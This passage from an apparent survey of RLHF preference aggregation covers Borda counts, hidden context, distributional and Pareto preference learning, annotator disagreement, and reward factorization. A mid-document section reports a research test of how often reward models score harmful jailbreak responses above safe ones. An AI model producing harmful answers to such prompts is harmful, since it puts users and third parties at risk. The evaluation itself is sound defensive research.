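B beats A only because C is included in the comparisons. If annotators had compared only A and B, A would have won by 55% to 45%, with each annotator's preference between the two unchanged.

In practice, the candidates usually come from a language model, which may produce some kinds of answer much more often than others. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for any such mixture, with each opponent weighted by how often it appears. In the example, B wins if answers like C make up more than 10% of the candidates, and A wins if they make up less. The ranking of A and B therefore depends on how often the model that wrote the candidates produces answers like C. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, but the developer has to decide how to measure similarity.

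Developers often pool labels differently, by reducing each pair to its majority label before training, and this also changes the result. Halpern and colleagues point out that using majority labels replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the Borda count gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose the 55% who like A best make B look worse than they think it is by ranking the answers A, C, B. B's Borda count falls to 0.45 and C's rises to 0.5, while A stays at 0.55 and wins. To a researcher studying the labels, these annotators would seem to prefer C, the cautious answer, to B, the compromise.

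### When strong preferences belong to a minority

Some developers may want the response with the highest average score across people, so that strong preferences count for more than weak ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count ranks responses in the same order as their average scores if people's deviations from the average are random and follow the same distribution for every response, with a mild condition on the distribution's shape. Contested responses can break this assumption because people's opinions of them vary more than their opinions of other responses.

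Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps US high school students with college applications. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. Suppose these users are 80% of the total and each loses 1 point when the chatbot mentions the grant, while each of the others gains 20 points because they learn how to afford college. Mentioning the grant therefore gains users 3.2 points on average, but 80% of the labels favor responses that omit it, so the reward model learns to score those responses higher.

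A better algorithm could not solve this problem in general. If the low-income students gained only 1 point each, the average effect would be negative, but the choices would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average score from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

### When everyone agrees and the model does not

Real reward models also violate the assumption that every response can have any score. They compute scores from shared features, so changing a weight to fit one pair changes the scores of other responses too.

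The Borda count guarantees that if everyone prefers B to C, B scores higher. Halpern and colleagues prove that a linear reward model does not guarantee this, and can score C above B even after training on every annotator's complete preferences. Training fits a single set of weights to all the pairs as well as possible. If two responses differ mainly in features that matter a great deal in other pairs, the weights that suit those other pairs can put the two in the wrong order. Later work extended the result to more flexible models. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how often they occur in practice.

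The theorem therefore describes the target of pooled training better than it describes what a particular reward model has learned. In a small simulation, though, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the learned rewards closely matched the Borda count. The options were numbers between 0 and 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. Half the people valued an option of 0.8 or more at twice its number, and the other half valued it at zero. The average value of the option at 1 was twice that of the option at 0.5, but the Borda count puts the option at 0.5 ahead because half the people rank the option at 1 at the bottom.

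### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. In one version, a network outputs a mean and a variance for each response. The probability that A beats B is then the chance that a random draw from A's distribution is higher than a random draw from B's:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B))

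Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped function much like σ. If the variances are large, the probability stays near 50% even when the means are far apart. A second version, called categorical, assigns a probability to each possible score in a fixed list.

They tested both versions on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Annotators were told to choose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. When a reward model is trained on both halves together, its data doesn't include which instruction applied, so the instruction is hidden context.

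To measure the effect of hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated the share of the total variation in scores that came from differences between responses rather than from the spread within each response's distribution. In the version with means and variances, this share was 89% for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for the two combined. In the categorical version, the shares were 63%, 53% and 41%. Mixing the two objectives widened the distributions, as expected.

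They also collected jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and paired each with a safe response and a harmful one. The table gives the share of jailbreaks for which a reward model scored the harmful response higher, and the share of ordinary pairs in which it picked the response annotators had found more helpful.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Picks the more helpful response |
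|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, average score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, low score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, low score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The "low score" is the 1st percentile of a response's distribution of scores. A harmful but helpful response tends to have a wide distribution, so its 1st percentile is low even if its average is high. Using the 1st percentile reduced the preference for harmful responses, but learning a distribution alone did not. When responses were compared by their average scores, both new models preferred harmful ones more often than the ordinary model did.

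The hidden context in this experiment was a difference between two sets of instructions that were nearly opposite for these prompts. Differences between people may be subtler. Siththaranjan and colleagues also treat random error as a kind of hidden context, so a wide distribution could mean that people disagree or that each of them is inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues used a similar design to detect divided pairs, with modest success.

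### Forgetting who gave which label

A distribution of scores also loses the connection between one person's scores for different responses. Ruth gives the direct answer 3 points and the cautious one 1, and Sam does the reverse. Both answers therefore have the same distribution, with half the scores at 3 and half at 1. The two distributions don't show that the people who like one answer dislike the other.

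Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) show in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* why this matters for a sequence of decisions. Suppose a chatbot gives two replies. Two direct replies would please Ruth twice and Sam never, while one direct and one cautious reply would please each of them once. The second plan is fairer, but distributional preference learning cannot tell the plans apart, because it gives every reply the same distribution of scores. This matters to anyone looking for a contested direction, which depends on the same people favoring directness in one pair after another. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues do not consider it a problem when the model only has to judge the risk of a single response, as is common in language model training.

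As an alternative, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues propose Pareto-optimal preference learning, which produces a set of reward functions in the hope that one will fit each group of annotators. A reward function is Pareto-optimal if no other satisfies all the same labels plus at least one more. They argue that, if the labels contain no noise, the best policy for each group is Pareto-optimal in this sense.

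The method starts with a random collection of reward functions and puts the labels in a random order. It keeps the functions that agree with the first label, then those that also agree with the second, and so on until one function remains or the labels run out. If no remaining function agrees with a label, the method skips that label. It repeats this many times with new random orders, makes small random changes to the remaining functions, and starts again. Each run tends to select a function that suits the person whose labels came first, whether that is Ruth or Sam.

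The method also has no information about who gave each label. It relies on one reward function being able to satisfy all of Ruth's labels, but not both Ruth's and Sam's. This works less well if the labels contain errors, since a run may begin with a mistaken label and favor functions that agree with it. Choosing a function for a particular person also requires a few labels known to come from that person or their group.

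Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues repeated the simulation with options between 0 and 1, and their method recovered a suitable reward function for each of the two groups. A rival method that assumes Bradley-Terry choices recovered only one. On the jailbreak test, their method preferred the harmful response 17.6% of the time when they averaged the scores from all its reward functions, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary model. Using the 10th percentile of the scores instead lowered the rate to 15.0%, slightly worse than the 13.4% for categorical distributional learning with its low scores. Their method therefore showed no clear advantage over the best version of distributional learning on the language model test, although the test did not measure whether the reward functions suited different people.

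### Fixed camps and coin-tossers

All these methods try to make better use of the same labels, but the labels may not contain enough information. Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous choices, however many are collected, cannot distinguish a population split into camps with fixed preferences from one whose members choose at random. If two populations produce the same anonymous labels, no test can tell them apart better than chance in the worst case.

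They also prove that asking the same person twice supplies the missing information about persistent disagreement. With labels of +1 and −1, the product of two labels is +1 if they match and −1 if they differ, so:

P(two labels differ) = (1 − average product of the two labels) / 2

Each annotator has a personal average label for the pair, which might be +1 for Ruth, −1 for Sam and 0 for someone who tosses a coin. Write μ for the mean of these personal averages. If the two labels come from different annotators, their average product is μ². If both come from the same annotator, it is the mean of the squared personal averages. That mean equals μ² plus the variance of the personal averages, which is the persistent disagreement. Subtracting one probability from the other removes μ²:

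P(two annotators differ) − P(one annotator differs from themselves) = persistent disagreement / 2

The table applies this to four populations that all split 50/50.

| Population | Two annotators differ | One annotator differs from themselves | Persistent disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fixed camps | 50% | 0% | 1 |
| Two camps whose members follow their preference 88% of the time | 50% | 21% | 0.58 |
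| Coin-tossers | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| People with no preference who have to choose | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Single labels reveal only the first column of numbers, which is the same for everyone. Asking each annotator the same question repeatedly separates the camps from the rest, but it can't distinguish coin-tossers, who have a definite preference each time, though it can change, from people with no preference at all. To tell those two groups apart, annotators need an option such as "no preference". Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeated questions and this extra option together determine the average preference, the persistent disagreement and the share of answers that express no preference.

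The same ambiguity arises when most labels favor one answer. If 75% of labels favor the direct answer, three quarters of annotators might always choose it, or every annotator might choose it three times out of four. In both cases, a pooled reward model learns a reward gap of 1.1 points, and two randomly chosen annotators disagree 37.5% of the time. But an annotator who labels the pair twice always makes the same choice in the first case, and makes different choices 37.5% of the time in the second.

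#### The simulations

Saravanan and colleagues checked their results on simulated annotators. In one experiment, they built 143 populations in which 70% of labels favored one response, but varied the amount of persistent disagreement and the share of answers with no preference. With 100,000 labels from each population, the single labels looked essentially the same across populations.

Another experiment tested whether a developer could use the labels to decide how to handle disagreement. It used 360 simulated response pairs in three groups of 120, with the same average preferences in each group. The first group had little persistent disagreement and few answers with no preference, so the right action was to treat the disagreement as noise. The second had a lot of persistent disagreement, which called for personalization. In the third, many people had no preference, so the right action was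 to ask for more information.

The rule for single labels always treated disagreement as noise, which was right a third of the time. Adding repeated questions identified the pairs that called for personalization, but this rule could not recognize a lack of preference. A rule that added only a "no preference" option could recognize a lack of preference but could not tell which pairs called for personalization. The rule that used both reliably found the right action for all three kinds of pair.

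These experiments confirm the algebra, but they use data generated under the same assumptions as the proofs. They involve no human annotators or reward models.

They also give some idea of how many labels are needed. If persistent disagreement is close to zero on a pair with an even split, an estimate from 32 people who answer twice has a standard error of about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is precise enough to detect two fixed camps but not a mild division. Saravanan and colleagues derive a number of labels sufficient to choose the right action on every pair. For 360 pairs like the simulated ones and a 95% chance of getting them all right, their formula requires about 20,000 people to answer twice about each pair. The bound is cautious, and far fewer people would be enough in practice, but a developer still could not afford to measure persistent disagreement precisely for every pair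 in a large dataset.

#### What repeated questions leave open

The identity assumes that a person's second answer is independent of the first, apart from their stable preference. But someone who remembers the first answer may repeat it to appear consistent. If all the coin-tossers did this, they would look exactly like two fixed camps. Waiting longer between the questions might help, but people may change their minds in the meantime, which would make a real preference look like noise.

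Even if we measured disagreement perfectly, we would not know why people differ. Saravanan and colleagues stress that persistent disagreement includes stable differences in how annotators interpret the task, such as what they take "helpful" to mean.

The proofs also assume that people with no preference choose at random when they have to pick a response. Suppose 40% of annotators have no preference and always click on the first response, while the others split evenly. The first response then wins 70% of the labels, even though just as many annotators prefer the second. Saravanan and colleagues extend their proof to show that single labels no longer determine even the average preference if developers don't know how people with no preference choose. A "no preference" option would avoid the problem if people used it.

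Finally, persistent disagreement is measured one pair at a time, so it can show that annotators are divided over the two answers to the antidepressant question, but not that they are divided about directness, or that the same people would divide in the same way over a legal question. Learning this requires each person to label more than one pair. Halpern and colleagues report that, for linear preferences and under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough in principle to identify the types of annotator in a population and how common each type is. One comparison per annotator is not enough, however many annotators take part.

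## How can the directions that divide annotators be recovered?

If a dataset records who gave each label, a researcher can estimate a preference direction for each annotator and study how the directions differ. But this is hard because a direction in the activations of an 8-billion-parameter model has 4,096 numbers, and an annotator may have labeled only a few dozen pairs.

Low-rank reward factorization makes the problem smaller by assuming that everyone's direction is a mixture of the same few directions, differing only in the proportions. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapted this idea from recommender systems, which use many people's ratings to guess what one person will like.

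### Four annotators and two shared directions

The researcher starts with a trained model, leaves it unchanged, and reads off its activations for each response. The reward that annotator u gives to a response is then:

reward = activations · (V w_u)

V is a matrix whose K columns are the shared directions, and w_u is a list of K weights for annotator u.

Fitting means searching for the V and the weights that make the recorded choices most probable under the Bradley-Terry model. With 1,029 annotators and K = 8, this requires estimating about 41,000 numbers, compared with 4.2 million if each annotator had a separate direction.

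Suppose activations have three numbers instead of 4,096. The direct answer about antidepressants has activations (1, 3, 2) and the cautious one has (1, 2, 3). The columns of V are (1, 0, 0), which measures clarity, and (0, 1, −1), which measures directness. Both answers have clarity 1, but the direct answer has directness 1 and the cautious one has −1. Ruth and Sam have the same tastes as before, and two new annotators, Nadia and Owen, care only about clarity.

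| Annotator | Weights (clarity, directness) | Direction | Deviation from average | Picks the direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2, 1 | (2, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) | 88% |
| Sam | 2, −1 | (2, −1, 1) | (0, −1, 1) | 12% |
| Nadia | 2.5, 0 | (2.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | 50% |
| Owen | 1.5, 0 | (1.5, 0, 0) | (−0.5, 0, 0) | 50% |

The average of the four directions is (2, 0, 0), the consensus direction. The researcher can summarize the deviations from it with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the axis along which a set of vectors varies most, then the axis at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Here the first axis is directness, with 89% of the variation, and the second is clarity, with 11%.

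PCA shows only that people's weights differ along an axis. To find out whether the axis is contested, the researcher has to add the average weights back and check whether people's weights have opposite signs. The four weights on directness are 1, −1, 0 and 0, so a more direct answer pleases Ruth and displeases Sam. The weights on clarity vary too, but they are all positive, so clarity is not contested.

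The last step is to predict choices that were not used in the fitting. If the deviations are real, each annotator's own direction should predict these choices better than the consensus direction does. For pairs that differ only in directness, the consensus direction does no better than chance, while Ruth's and Sam's own directions predict the choice correctly 88% of the time.

### Reward Basis Decomposition

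Eldagla and colleagues built the split between average and deviation into the model itself, and called the result Reward Basis Decomposition. Each annotator's weights are a shared list w̄ plus a personal list δ_u, and fitting minimizes:

−(average log-probability of the recorded choices) + λ₁ ‖V w̄‖² + λ₂ × (average over annotators of ‖V δ_u‖²)

The last term penalizes large deviations, so each person's estimate stays close to the consensus unless their labels give enough evidence of a difference. Eldagla and colleagues chose the two penalties using separate validation pairs. They recommend analyzing the deviations V δ_u rather than the columns of V to get interpretable axes, because many versions of V make identical predictions.

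Reward Basis Decomposition allows negative weights, whereas LoRe requires each person's weights to be zero or more and to add up to 1. With a single shared direction, LoRe must give everyone a weight of 1, and therefore the same tastes. Reward Basis Decomposition can give Ruth a positive weight and Sam a negative one.

### A population with planted tastes

Eldagla and colleagues first tested the method on 60 artificial annotators. They chose which of ten concepts each annotator liked and which it disliked. For each of 60 prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 20 responses, a high and a low version for each concept. The researchers computed each annotator's choices on 240 pairs of responses, for a total of 14,400 pairs.

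All 60 annotators judged the same pool of responses. If each had judged responses written to suit their own tastes, a single direction might have predicted their choices just by detecting whom a response was written for. Annotators had opposite preferences in 37% of the distinct pairs. The table shows how often different directions predicted the preferred response on held-out prompts, for one random split of the data.

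| Direction used for each annotator | Correct |
|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model | 48% |
| One direction fitted to everyone | 52% |
| Another annotator's fitted direction | 58% |
| The annotator's own fitted direction | 91% |
| The planted direction | 100% |

With one shared direction, Reward Basis Decomposition was right 89% of the time and LoRe 51%. LoRe needed two shared directions to reach 89%, because it has to represent liking and disliking separately. Accuracy stopped improving at about four shared directions, although there were ten concepts.

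Accurate predictions did not guarantee that the fitted directions were correct. Eldagla and colleagues compared each fitted direction with all the planted ones. For about half of the annotators, the fitted direction was closer to another annotator's planted direction than to their own.

The test also favored the method, because the researchers computed the artificial choices from the same activations that the method reads. This made every taste a linear direction by construction, which real tastes may not be.

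### PRISM and Community Alignment

Eldagla and colleagues then applied the method to real people. Community Alignment has about 15,000 participants in five countries. They sampled 200 of those with at least 50 English-language pairs, and this sample had a median of 225 pairs per person. They also used 1,029 people from PRISM, who had a median of only 15 held-out pairs each.

On Community Alignment, the pretrained reward model picked the preferred response in 64.0% of held-out pairs. Reward Basis Decomposition did so in 67.0%, and LoRe in 60.8%. LoRe had memorized its training pairs, with 99.5% accuracy on them, compared with 72.5% for Reward Basis Decomposition.

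The whole improvement came from the consensus direction. To test this, Eldagla and colleagues set every personal deviation to zero after fitting and measured how much the accuracy changed. They repeated the comparison under conditions that might have revealed a personal signal.

| Test on Community Alignment | Change from adding personal deviations, in points |
|---|---|
| All fits, with 1 to 20 shared directions | −0.07 ± 0.19 |
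| One shared direction | −0.07 ± 0.07 |
| No penalty on deviations | −0.12 ± 0.24 |
| New people, 5 pairs each | −1.24 ± 1.29 |
| New people, 10 pairs each | −1.14 ± 0.97 |
| New people, 25 pairs each | −0.34 ± 0.36 |
| New people, 50 pairs each | −0.53 ± 0.34 |

Restricting the test to the 141 people with at least 200 pairs, or the 37 with at least 250, produced no gain either. On both Community Alignment and PRISM, a person's own direction predicted their choices no better than a randomly chosen stranger's. For the artificial annotators, an annotator's own direction did better than a randomly chosen other annotator's by an average of 40 points.

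The number of shared directions made little difference on Community Alignment. This result doesn't show how many contested directions exist, because only the consensus helped, and a single shared direction is enough to represent it.

These results contradict an earlier success on PRISM. Bose and colleagues reported that, with fewer than four training examples per person, LoRe was right on 71.0% of held-out pairs, compared with 62.5% for a model trained on pooled labels. Eldagla and colleagues found that the released code formatted chosen responses as ordinary text but rejected ones as Python lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the rejected response by its punctuation. Correcting this error reduced LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. The error also affected Bose and colleagues' published figures, according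 to private correspondence that Eldagla and colleagues cite.

### Named concepts and random directions

Eldagla and colleagues had no reliable personal directions to interpret, so they compared the consensus direction from Community Alignment with 11 named concepts. For each concept, a language model wrote pairs of responses that differed on that concept, and the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction from the pairs. They measured its similarity to the consensus direction by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

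Random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. Eldagla and colleagues used 10,000 of them to estimate the level expected by chance. Seven concepts exceeded that level: confidence (0.077), helpfulness (0.065), fluency (0.062), diversity (0.060), formatting (0.053), repetition (−0.041) and factuality (0.035). Sycophancy, safety, values and creativity did not. After the researchers removed the part of the consensus direction shared with the pretrained reward model, only the first five concepts still exceeded the chance level.

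These similarities are too large to be chance, but they are small. A cosine of 0.077 means that the confidence direction accounts for about 0.6% of the consensus direction's squared length. Several concept directions are also nearly identical (safety and values have a cosine of 0.98), so the seven matches are not independent findings. The similarity for diversity no longer exceeded chance when a different language model wrote the example texts.

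Response length didn't explain the choices either, since picking the response with more words was right only 50.8% of the time.

### Too little data, or too little disagreement?

To check whether PRISM has enough labels per person, Eldagla and colleagues planted a disagreement in it. They kept the real activations but removed any existing preference along a chosen direction, then made half the people favor that direction and half oppose it. With 15 pairs per person, accuracy rose from 54% without the planted disagreement to 83% with it. PRISM therefore has enough labels per person to reveal a strong disagreement.

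The planted division was very strong, though, at half the typical distance between the activations of two responses. In 4,096 dimensions, two responses normally differ along a random direction by about 1/64 of that distance, so the planted division was about 32 times as large as that difference. Eldagla and colleagues report no test with a weaker division.

Accuracy is also insensitive to modest differences in taste. Suppose the consensus direction scores one answer 0.4 points above the other, but an annotator's own direction scores it 0.2 points below. She picks that answer 45% of the time, so her own direction is right on 55% of such pairs and the consensus on 45%. On pairs where both directions favor the same answer, they are equally accurate.

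A theoretical result helps to explain what more data could achieve. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, studied reward models that adapt to each person, and derived a limit on how far a model's error on its training data can differ from its error across the population. With m people and n labels from each, the main part of the limit is proportional to:

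√((W / n + B) / m)

W is how much the model's error varies across one person's labels, and B is how much the average error varies between people. Collecting more labels from each person reduces only the part due to W, while recruiting more people reduces both parts. In this study, Community Alignment had many labels per person but only 200 people, and PRISM had few labels per person from about 1,000 people.

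Barreto and colleagues also show that when everyone agrees, a personal model's extra flexibility doesn't help, and the model may need more data to be as accurate as a shared one. In Community Alignment, the deviations estimated for new people were most harmful when the method had only five or ten pairs to learn from, which is consistent with fitting noise.

#### Asking the same people again

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that doesn't depend on linear directions. They brought back 530 PRISM participants about two years later to talk with four models without knowing which was which. The first was trained on everyone's pooled PRISM preferences. The second was trained on the same preferences, labelled by participant, and used a learned code for each person. The third was the original model, and the fourth was given a description of the participant in its prompt.

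Participants preferred the personalized model's first response 31.8% of the time, the pooled model's 28.5%, the original model's 22.0% and the prompted model's 17.7%. So about two thirds of the personalized model's lead over the original came from training on other people's preferences as well as the participant's own. After longer conversations, participants rated the personalized model 1.5 points higher than the pooled one on a 100-point scale, but did not rank it first significantly more often.

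Inconsistency may partly explain why the gain is small. When participants both rated and ranked the same four conversations, their highest-rated model was also their top-ranked one only 69% of the time. Pooled training can also learn some individual differences indirectly, because people with different tastes tend to ask about different things. Changing tastes don't seem to be the reason, since 92% of participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave still reflected their preferences.

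PRISM therefore probably contains some information about individual preferences, but not much, and 15 pairs per person may be too few for a linear method to find it. Lack of data is a less convincing explanation for Community Alignment, where even people with more than 200 pairs showed no gain. The sample probably has no large linear divisions like the planted ones. It may have smaller ones, or divisions that the reward model's activations don't represent linearly, or that the model lost when its developers trained it to produce a single score.

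Bose and colleagues also tested LoRe on real people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, using 40 annotators who had each labeled about 4,000 pairs. With 150 training pairs per person, LoRe predicted 66.5% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 63.7% for a pooled model. Eldagla and colleagues did not repeat this experiment, so it is unclear whether the formatting error affected it.

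### When many people judge the same pairs

If annotators judge the same pairs of responses, a researcher can put their choices in a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) first apply singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, to such a table. This approximates each person's choices as a weighted sum of a few shared patterns. They then train a network to predict these patterns from the text of the responses, while adjusting each person's weights to fit the choices better. Without the decomposition, results varied much more between training runs.

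PRISM participants almost never rated the same prompts, so Shenfeld and colleagues had language models imitate them and produce 50 labels for each prompt. Their method predicted these labels much better than a pooled model did. Using more than six shared directions helped little.

However, labels from a language model imitating participants may not contain the real participants' disagreements. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues gave a language model each participant's profile and actual conversations with four models. It picked the participant's favorite of the four 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It reproduced the four models' overall popularity well, so its errors were mainly about individual differences, which a search for contested directions needs.

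Shenfeld and colleagues also created 84 artificial users, each with two traits, such as a preference for short answers. They asked GPT-4 to name each recovered axis based on the responses at its two ends. Some of the names, including "Informal vs. Formal", matched traits they had given the users.

They then tested the axes on 28 volunteers. The method estimated each volunteer's weights from 15 comparisons. Each volunteer then made 15 more comparisons, between a standard GPT-4o response and a version adapted to them. The adapted version won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). But the volunteers never saw responses adapted to someone else, so some of the improvement may have come from changes that almost anyone would like, as most of it did in PRISM-X.

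### Axes found without identities

Most preference datasets don't record who gave each label. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to extract several kinds of preference from such data. For each of about 550,000 pairs, they subtract the rejected response's activations from the chosen response's. They then subtract the average difference and use PCA to find the axes along which the differences vary most. Each axis becomes a separate reward model.

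The labels have very little influence on these axes. Reversing a label turns a difference z into −z, but the variance along an axis depends on squares, which are the same for both. Labels matter only through the average difference, which Luo and colleagues subtract. That average reflects what annotators tend to agree on, so their disagreements have almost no effect on the axes.

Suppose Ruth and Sam each label many pairs in which one answer is more direct by 2 points. Ruth always chooses the more direct answer and Sam always chooses the less direct one, so the difference in directness between the chosen and rejected answers is always +2 for Ruth and −2 for Sam, and the variance across both is 4. Two annotators who chose at random would produce the same mixture of +2 and −2, so PCA would find the same axis, as the proof by Saravanan and colleagues implies.

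PCA finds how responses differ, whether or not those differences divide people. If the answers also differ in length by 10 points, the variance along length is 100, so length ranks first, ahead of directness, even if it affects nobody's choice. An axis on which everyone agrees can rank high too. If everyone picks the clearer answer, and the gap in clarity is 1 point in half the pairs and 9 in the rest, the variance along clarity is 16.

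Luo and colleagues argue that preference learning leads approximately to the same axes as PCA. They derive the equation Σw = (2λ/c)w, where Σ is the covariance matrix, w is the preference direction, and λ is a positive penalty. If c were positive, w would be one of the PCA axes. But c is the slope of 1 − σ(x) at zero, which is −1/4, so the variance along any nonzero w would have to be negative. Since variance can't be negative, the only solution is w = 0. This is expected, because centering removes the average difference between chosen and rejected responses.

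The axes can still be useful in combination. Luo and colleagues tested them on sets of comparisons, each judged by a single criterion such as humor or scientific rigor. With an open reward model of 2 billion parameters, an ordinary single reward score was right 71% of the time. Weighting 100 PCA axes by how well they predicted five examples of each criterion raised this to 90%. Weighting 100 random directions the same way reached 85%, so most of the improvement came from the five examples. With a larger model, the single score was right 84% of the time, the weighted PCA axes 93% and the weighted random directions 88%.

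Some individual axes matched a criterion closely, and one was right on 96% of the humor comparisons. But Luo and colleagues picked the best of 100 axes using the same examples they used to report its accuracy. With about 80 examples, the best of 100 random guessers would be right about 64% of the time. The humor axis's accuracy is far above that, but the test doesn't show that annotators disagree about how funny a response should be.

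### Votes in online deliberation

In online deliberations, participants write their own opinions and vote on or rate other statements about the same topic, so the data link each person's words to their choices. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) uses 11 such datasets, with 1,462 participants and topics such as abortion, Brexit and the minimum wage.

They started with an ordinary text-embedding model, which tends to place texts close together if they use similar words. For example, one participant wrote that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. The model gave this statement a similarity of 0.87 to one that reversed the opinion in almost the same words, but only 0.82 to one that expressed the same opinion in different words.

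Blair and colleagues kept the embedding model fixed and learned a projection L that reduces each text to 20 numbers. A participant's predicted liking for a statement is:

liking = −‖L(participant's own text) − L(statement)‖²

Fitting adjusts L so that participants are closer to statements they supported than to ones they didn't. L is the same for everyone who discusses a topic, and the participant's own text replaces the personal weights w_u. The method can therefore make predictions for someone who has never voted.

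Given two statements, the projection correctly identified which one a participant preferred in 77.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the original embedding. Accuracy stopped rising at about 20 dimensions. The researchers had GPT-4o write pairs in which the similarly worded statement expressed the opposite opinion. On these pairs, the projection was right 81.1% of the time and the original embedding 48.3%, although the projection had never been trained on such pairs.

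The result on the artificial pairs is good evidence that the projection captures which side a participant is on. The result on real votes is harder to interpret because some statements appeal to almost everyone, and a model can predict many votes by recognizing those statements. Blair and colleagues compared only versions of the projection that use the participant's own text, so their comparison doesn't separate general appeal from personal agreement.

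The success on deliberation platforms is consistent with the null results on PRISM and Community Alignment. Deliberation platforms choose topics on which people are known to differ, and participants state their positions in their own words before the method predicts anything. When an annotator compares two chatbot answers about hot pot, the topic wasn't chosen for known disagreement and the annotator hasn't stated a position. Blair and colleagues also fitted a new projection for each topic, so a direction that separates the two sides on Brexit may be unrelated to disagreements about chatbot responses.

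## Which features of responses do annotators disagree about?

Fitting a direction to each annotator's choices produces unlabeled vectors that someone then has to interpret. Other methods start by describing responses with features a person can understand, such as whether a response uses bullet points, and then look for differences in how annotators' choices depend on those features.

### From response pairs to readable features

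*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find the features. The method first computes an embedding of each response in a pair with an ordinary text-embedding model, then subtracts one embedding from the other. The resulting 1,536 numbers describe how the two responses differ.

The autoencoder represents each difference using a dictionary of 32 features, with about four active per pair. Larger dictionaries mostly added redundant features. A feature's strength can be positive or negative. A feature for directness would be positive when the direct answer about antidepressants came first in the pair and negative when it came second.

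Next, a language model reads five pairs of responses in which a feature is strong and briefly describes how the responses differ. Another language model reads 300 new pairs and picks the response in each that better fits the description, or neither. Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if these picks correlate significantly with the feature's strength.

The last step is a logistic regression on the preference labels:

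P(first response wins) = σ(α + β × feature strength + γ × difference in length)

A positive β means annotators tend to choose the response with more of the feature when the difference in length is held constant. Movva and colleagues also express this tendency as a change in win rate.

Only the regression uses the labels. The earlier steps show which preferences a dataset could reveal, since annotators can't express a preference about a feature that never varies within a pair. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked participants to start conversations about their values. But PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's responses came from one model prompted to write four answers with diverse values, so they differ more in content, such as whether they discuss the environment.

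### How much do the features explain?

Movva and colleagues measured predictive performance by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Across seven datasets, the readable features averaged 0.672 and a reward model with 3 billion parameters averaged 0.766. By their calculation, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing and 84% of the full embeddings' improvement.

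The readable features captured 93% of the reward model's improvement on LMArena, a website where the public votes on chatbot answers, and 77% on PRISM, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. The list of features therefore leaves out most of what a reward model uses to predict choices in HH-RLHF.

Community Alignment includes some annotators' own explanations of their choices, which the method did not use. A language model classified about 60% of these explanations as mentioning at least one of the four active features, compared with about a third for four randomly chosen inactive features.

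Methods that yield more readable features can predict preferences less accurately. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) used the same kind of autoencoder to predict the choices of three AI judges. The autoencoder yielded usable descriptions for 18 of 32 features, compared with 4 of 32 for PCA, and the two methods predicted about equally well, with AUCs of 0.61 to 0.67. Networks trained directly on the judges' choices reached AUCs of 0.81 to 0.84 but yielded at most six readable features. Those networks also took the prompt as input, which may account for some of their advantage.

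### Preferences that reverse between datasets

The table gives some of the effects that Movva and colleagues found, in percentage points.

| Feature of the response | Dataset | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the user's request | LMArena | −31 |
| Carries out violent or illegal requests | HH-RLHF | −14 |
| Won't give opinions on controversial topics | PRISM | −14 |
| Gives definite opinions instead of staying neutral | PRISM | −8 |
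| Gives a definite, unqualified answer | Reddit | +8 |
| Uses headings, lists and bold type | LMArena | +19 |
| Emphasizes sustainability | Community Alignment | −34 |

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so features don't correspond exactly across datasets. To compare preferences directly, Movva and colleagues had a language model look for the same features in 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to win on Reddit and LMArena but less likely on HH-RLHF. A critical stance that stressed negative consequences made a response more likely to win on Reddit but less likely on Community Alignment.

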